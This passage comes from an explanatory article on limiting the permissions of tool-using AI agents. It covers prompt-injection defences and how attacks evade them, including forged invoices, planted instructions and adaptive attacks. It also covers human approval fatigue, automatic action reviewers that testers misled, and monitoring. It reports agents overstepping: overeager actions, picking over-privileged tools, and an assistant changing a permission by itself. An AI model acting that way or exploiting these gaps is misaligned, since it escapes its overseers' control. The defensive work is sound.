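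The researchers counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the program alerted the user, since the user might then decline. The 0% therefore means no attack got through without an alert. It does not measure how many people would have clicked "approve". The system raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every tool call. At that rate, 200 invoices would produce about 300 alerts.

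The protection also reduced the number of tasks completed. In a comparison with other defences on AgentDojo, the protected agent completed 62% of tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 81% if successful attacks are ignored. The researchers analysed 108 tasks that only the unprotected agents had completed and attributed about three quarters of the failures to models mishandling the placeholders or the queries about them. Newer models might do better, but that cannot be determined from these results.

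Prompt Flow Integrity has no counterpart to P_task. It checks where a value came from but not whether the task needs the action, and the trusted agent keeps all of Ana's rights. If the company marks the accounting system's data as trusted, the agent can delete a colleague's draft without triggering an alert.

### Rules about the path between tools

SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, checks the path that information has taken before a tool call. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which system-wide rules apply whatever an agent decides. For each request, the program draws a graph with an arrow for every transfer of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Ana's request would produce this path:

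user → invoice agent → read_invoice → invoice agent → create_draft_payment

Before running a tool, the program compares the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific. The first rule that matches decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. The rules refer to labels. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. For the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The researchers wrote four rules themselves:

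- Unverified results from an external tool must not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Highly sensitive personal data must not lead to an email.
- Unverified database content must not lead to a tool above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent must not reach such a tool, either directly or through another agent.

With these rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Against an unprotected agent, 39% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and between 7% and 80% on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. The only evidence on confused deputies is a case study in which a downloaded search agent told a smart lock agent to open the front door, and the fourth rule blocked the call.

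The researchers measured completed work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, after combining each of its conversations into a single request:

| Tools the task needs | Correct calls, unprotected agent | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

In the original conversations, correctness on two-tool tasks was 50.00% with SEAgent's memory component switched on, compared with 74.39% without protection. The researchers also ran a multi-agent benchmark with the policies switched off, so it did not measure the work that the rules would block.

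Only two harmless tasks set off a false alarm. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also let anyone who edits an article influence those actions.

Ana's company would face the same choice over invoices. If it labels the invoice reader as external and unverified, and drafting payments as moderately sensitive, the first rule stops the agent from drafting any payment after it reads an invoice, so the agent can't do its job at all. If the company labels invoices as trusted, the forged one gets through. The rules can't distinguish honest invoices from forged ones because they track only which tools information moves between, and both kinds take the same path.

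When no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying by default, because a forgotten rule then causes a refusal that somebody will notice. SEAgent's four rules would not have stopped the leak in Noma's GitHub demonstration if the team had labelled posting a comment as low in sensitivity, because the only rule about private data covers email. Ji and colleagues present the four rules as a baseline for others to extend.

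They also define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request needs, which is the same set as P_task. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance and use the path rules as a substitute. Their design assumes that agents overstep only when an outsider prompts them to, so it does not cover the deletion of a colleague's draft.

### The smallest set of scopes for a plan

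Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, come closer to working out what a task needs. Their system takes the agent's plan, which is a list of the calls it intends to make, and a table from each service's public documentation that shows which OAuth scopes allow which calls. It then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Each scope s has a variable x_s, which is 1 if the set includes the scope and 0 if not:

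minimise Σ cost(s) · x_s, where at least one chosen scope allows each planned call

The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it allows. Suppose the accounting system offers these three scopes, and the plan is to read an invoice and create a draft:

| Scope | Calls it allows | Calls relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| invoices.read | 4 | Read an invoice |
| payments.draft | 3 | Create a draft |
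| clerk.basic | 6 | Read an invoice, create a draft, delete a draft |

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives invoices.read and payments.draft, at a cost of 4 + 3 = 7. The solver selects clerk.basic, at a cost of 6. But clerk.basic also lets the agent delete drafts, which most companies would consider worse than one extra call. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so least privilege alone does not determine which is smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases with its cost model and does not discuss whether the optimum is unique. Calls often have more than one route to authorization, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 do.

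Zhu and colleagues allow other cost models, so a company could assign deletion a high cost. Counting calls also doesn't account for whose data they reach. For example, MiniScope treats Google's scope for reading public calendar events as equivalent to its scope for reading events on the user's own calendars, because both allow the same calls.

After solving, MiniScope asks the user to approve any new scopes, either once, for the session, or permanently. It then checks every call and attaches the user's real credential only if an approved scope covers the call. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to the mailbox, and the user refuses. MiniScope does not stop an attack that stays within an approved scope, including one that only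 changes an argument, such as the forger's account number.

The researchers evaluated how small the permissions were, how much time the system took and how often it asked users for confirmation, but not how many attacks it stopped. The system increased running time by 1% to 6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, it asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The researchers also compared ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to outside services with the minimum permissions their advertised functions required, and found six with excess permissions. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that allowed 50 kinds of call when 32 would have been enough.

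### Tests with attackers who know the defence

The two 0% results are not comparable, even though both come from AgentDojo. Both teams also ran IsolateGPT, an older defence, on that benchmark. Kim and colleagues found successful attacks in 72% of tasks, while Ji and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.82%. Kim and colleagues had added attacks that supply false data instead of instructions, and they counted a task as successfully attacked if either kind worked. A defence that does well against one set of attacks may do badly against another. When Ji and colleagues put instructions into the documents that IsolateGPT's planning component retrieved, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded.

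Narisetty and colleagues object more broadly that researchers usually test these systems with attacks written before the defence existed, while a real attacker can study the defence first. They cite a study of twelve defences that rely mainly on models to recognise or resist hostile text. Most had near-zero reported attack success rates, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time.

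The team then retested Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against rules that a language model has written. Progent's developers had reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In the retest, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed specifically against Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases, no more often than the standard attacks.

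This result is mildly encouraging for checks outside the model. But the researchers, at the company LaunchSafe, used a single handwritten attack template and a weak model, and they call the result one small data point. They did not retest Prompt Flow Integrity, SEAgent or MiniScope.

### Who writes down what the task needs

These three systems avoid writing P_task directly. Prompt Flow Integrity checks the source of a value, and SEAgent checks its path. MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, which an attacker may have influenced, and relies on the user to reject a bad plan. A company that wants the full check needs a P_task for every request.

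**Hand-written rules** suit recurring jobs. Ana's company could write one template for invoice payments that allows the agent to read the invoice named in the request and create one draft, up to a maximum amount, to the account in the supplier's record. The template would block a payment to the forged account number, but it would also block a legitimate task that needs something its author did not foresee, such as a credit note that reduces the amount due. Zhu and colleagues object that such policies take expertise to write and often fail to adapt to what agents are asked to do.

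Before adopting a policy, a company can measure how much it hinders the agent's work. *Permission Denied* (2026) introduces Boundary-Bench, which runs coding agents on an existing benchmark without restrictions and again under limits on network access, files and system privileges, then compares success and cost. Ana's company could run the same comparison on last month's invoices. A template that fails on 3 of 200 is probably acceptable, but if it fails on 60, somebody will be tempted to switch it off.

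**Rules derived from scopes** require much less writing, because the service has already grouped its operations. Once the user approves the scopes, they cover every call in the plan, so they rarely block planned work. However, they can allow far more than the task needs. In the requests that Zhu and colleagues tested, the smallest sufficient scopes still allowed about 30 kinds of call on average, although many requests needed only one.

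**Rules proposed by a model** can be as specific as the request. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts what authority the task will need before any text from the code repository or any tool output is available. Ordinary software then turns the prediction into a ceiling on authority for the whole task, including work by sub-agents. Because the software sets the ceiling before the agent reads any files, text in those files cannot influence it. But the model also has to make its prediction without the information in those files. For example, the request "draft the payment for invoice 2093" does not show that the invoice refers to a purchase order the agent will have to read.

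*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a related system, PAuth, which derives permissions for exact operations and values from the user's request. It reports that PAuth allowed every harmless task and blocked every hostile call in a benchmark. These results need independent confirmation because PAuth's developers also created the benchmark. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that dividing a request into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended.

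*Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which other leading models omitted permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. For Ana's task, a model might propose permission to read invoice 2093, which she needs, and to delete drafts, which she doesn't, but omit the permission she needs to draft the payment. Telling the model to be stricter may remove the deletion permission, but it won't add the missing one.

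Models also tend to select tools with more privileges than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose the more privileged tool in over 30% of cases.

In an easier test by Zhu and colleagues, models received a finished plan and the table of scopes, and had to select the scopes with the least privilege. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more kinds of call than MiniScope's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's allowed 47% more. Newer models have replaced these, and the comparison treats MiniScope's own solution as correct. The results still suggest that software should select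 the scopes, since the selection is a calculation.

A model can also judge each call as it comes up, without writing a list in advance. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to reduce permission prompts in its coding agent. The classifier missed about nine of 52 overeager actions (17%). Anthropic had selected these actions for the test, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. In the *MasDrift* tests, checking each call against the user's original request also let some reserved actions through, although it blocked little necessary work.

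The company can use different methods for different actions. Few of the agent's actions move money or delete records, so people can write the rules for those by hand, including where an account number must come from. A model can propose the remaining permissions from Ana's request, and the program can prompt her when a call falls outside them. The other two sets limit the damage from a bad proposal, because the check cannot allow anything beyond the nine actions that Ana and the agent have in common.

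## Human approval, temporary access and monitoring

Agents sometimes make calls that the company hasn't planned for. While drafting the payment for invoice 2093, Ana's agent may find that the invoice refers to a purchase order the agent doesn't have permission to read. The policy check can refuse the call, which stops the work, or pause the call until a person decides. If the person approves, the agent should be able to read that one purchase order, and only for this task.

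### One request for temporary access

Vivek Vuppala, whose team's assistant tried to change a permission by itself, describes in Biometric Update how a request for extra access should work. In his example, an employee named Emily has a customer review the next day, so she asks the company's assistant for viewing access to the usage dashboard for a customer, Acme.

1. The software takes Emily's identity from her login. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what she may know about, and asks her to choose if two dashboards match.
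2. A policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
3. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
4. The request system compares the submission with this record and accepts it once. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.
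5. A designated approver decides whether Emily gets the access.
6. A separate service reads the approved details from the record and ignores anything the agent says about them. It checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, then makes the change.

Emily authorizes the agent to request access, and the approver decides whether to grant it. The agent's temporary authority therefore covers submitting one request. Emily's viewing access is separate and could outlast the customer review unless somebody gives it an end date too. For high-impact actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when an agent needs them. Ana's agent could get a token that lets it read one purchase order and expires after ten minutes.

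These steps don't protect Emily if the agent can confirm on her behalf. An agent that controls her browser can click "approve", and the record would show consent she never gave. Vuppala considers a login session sufficient for routine requests, but wants riskier ones to require something the agent cannot produce, such as a biometric check or a passkey, which is a private key on her device that signs a confirmation only after she unlocks it. Vuppala also wants the record to include what Emily saw, so that her approval covers only that. Otherwise a manipulated agent could describe one action and submit another.

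A passkey shows that Emily was there and agreed. It doesn't show that she read the request.

### How carefully people approve

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which commonly ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure does not prove that users are careless.

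The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

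The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing approval prompts with automatic review. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve most of them.

Surveys suggest a milder problem, as one would expect when people describe their own habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that agents lose their speed advantage if he has to click something every ten seconds.

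Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with several kinds of sensitive action.

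Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt typically shows a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

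Reviewing the result afterwards has a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but their checks could not have exposed the hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

### Rules set in advance

A company could reduce approval prompts by having people set general rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and asked about the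 rest. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Approved when asked about an action beyond the task | Actions beyond the task blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, which asks when unsure | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

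The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, but blocked fewer unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared, and they usually approved those prompts. People who chose "never" saw no prompt, so the 67% leaves out some of the most cautious participants. The last column includes them, and the group with rules still had the weakest protection.

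Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the rules group, so the assignment was not fully random. The experiment still gives reason not to assume that a company has set limits just because it has asked its staff to write rules.

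### Asking less often without losing control

South expects people to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread, and to approve them by reflex. Broad approval in advance avoids this but conflicts with least privilege. Users who tire of prompts often choose broad approval themselves. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which in effect allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

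**Approving a plan** lets a person make one considered decision instead of many small ones. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people read plans, although they may reject many because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger. Ana would also approve the plan before the agent has read the invoice, so her approval would not protect against instructions hidden in the invoice unless the program compares later calls with the plan.

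**Asking for approval only for serious actions** keeps prompts rare. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. Ana's company needs a prompt before the agent changes a supplier's bank details, but not before it reads an invoice. The classification can still miss harm that takes two steps, such as reading a payslip and then posting it in a public notice.

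**Automatic review** has a separate model decide whether to approve an agent's action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. Without automatic review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and went back to the user in 3.

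The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of those with certain prompt injections. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee, because their own testers misled it into approving commands.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), while the testers refused 143. The reviewer missed only 6 of those 143, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through. Adding a tired human to the automatic review would therefore have made little difference.

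Dangerous commands are easier to recognise than actions that are wrong only because nobody asked for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines overeager actions that the reviewer let through in the earlier test. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For instance, a request to "clean up" a piece of work does not give permission to overwrite its history.

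This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has read. This protects it from hostile instructions in that text, but also prevents it from checking where a value came from. If Ana's company used such a reviewer, a draft payment with the forger's account number would look the same to it as one with the supplier's. Anthropic says the system should not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

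The six agencies say that the people who design or operate the system should decide which of these methods applies to each action, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent built to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A model can judge individual requests under rules that people have set, but it should not be able to change the rules. The scope of each approval also matters. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. If Ana chose the second option for draft payments, she would not be prompted if a forged invoice later in the session led the agent to draft a payment.

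### What monitoring adds

Suppose Ana does approve the payment on the forged invoice. Earlier log lines could not show the investigator what she had asked for, but the company's policy check knows the user, the agent and the task, so it can write a fuller record:

```
time      2026-10-05 14:02:11
person    ana
agent     agent-invoice-07
task      518, "Draft the payment for invoice 2093"
action    create_draft_payment  invoice=2093  amount=1840.00 EUR
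source    recipient's account number taken from the invoice
approval  ana, by passkey, 14:02:05; amount, account and source shown
result    allowed
```

The investigator can now tell which agent drafted the payment, for whom and on what instruction. The record also shows that the account number came from the invoice and that the prompt displayed this to Ana. It does not show whether she compared the number with the supplier's existing details, why the model used that number, or whether the invoice was genuine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording what information an agent retrieved, keeping agents from writing to the logs, and requiring human approval for any request to delete logs. Such records seem uncommon, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents do.

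The company can also alert its security team if agent-invoice-07 opens a payslip, gains a new permission or drafts far more payments than usual. The agencies suggest that some alerts should pause the agent automatically. However, the rise in payments at the end of the month will trigger false alarms, and the alerts will miss a single forged payment for an ordinary amount.

Reviewers can use the record of past use to decide which permissions to remove. If the agent has used 2 of its 40 permissions in three months, the other 38 are candidates for removal. Organizations often leave unused permissions in place because the agent may need some of them for a yearly task. Michael Scott of Immuta argues in Help Net Security that an agent should not keep broad access just because it might need it again someday. This is easier to put into practice with a working procedure for temporary access, because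 the agent can request the missing permission when the yearly task comes up.

If something goes wrong, the company has to disable agent-invoice-07's account, revoke its refresh tokens and stop the jobs it gave to sub-agents, whose tokens may otherwise keep working until they expire. The company should also hold the payments the agent has already drafted.

Expiry, alerts and shutdown limit how long misuse lasts and how often it happens, but they do not prevent the first misuse. If the agent drafts a payment every two minutes and somebody responds to an alert after an hour, it can create 30 more drafts before then. The company has time to catch these drafts because a person must approve each one before any money moves, but it cannot undo the leak of a salary.

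### Widening access in stages

The agencies also advise companies to start agents on low-risk tasks with little access and to extend both gradually. Continuous evaluation should decide when an agent gets more freedom and when it loses some again. The agent must not be able to move itself to riskier work. For the invoice agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do |
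|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read selected invoices and suggest an amount | Ana enters every payment herself |
| 2 | Create draft payments | Ana checks each draft |
| 3 | Create small drafts overnight for known suppliers | Staff check a sample, and all unusual drafts |

People continue to approve the payments themselves at every stage.

The company needs a test for moving from one stage to the next, and a short run without errors proves less than it seems to. Suppose Ana checks 200 drafts and finds no mistakes. If errors are independent, the highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

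(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

This gives a rate of about 1.5%, or three wrong drafts in a night of 200 invoices. The calculation also assumes that future invoices resemble the ones Ana checked. If all 200 of those were genuine, the result is almost no evidence of how the agent handles a forged one, so the company should include forgeries in the test.
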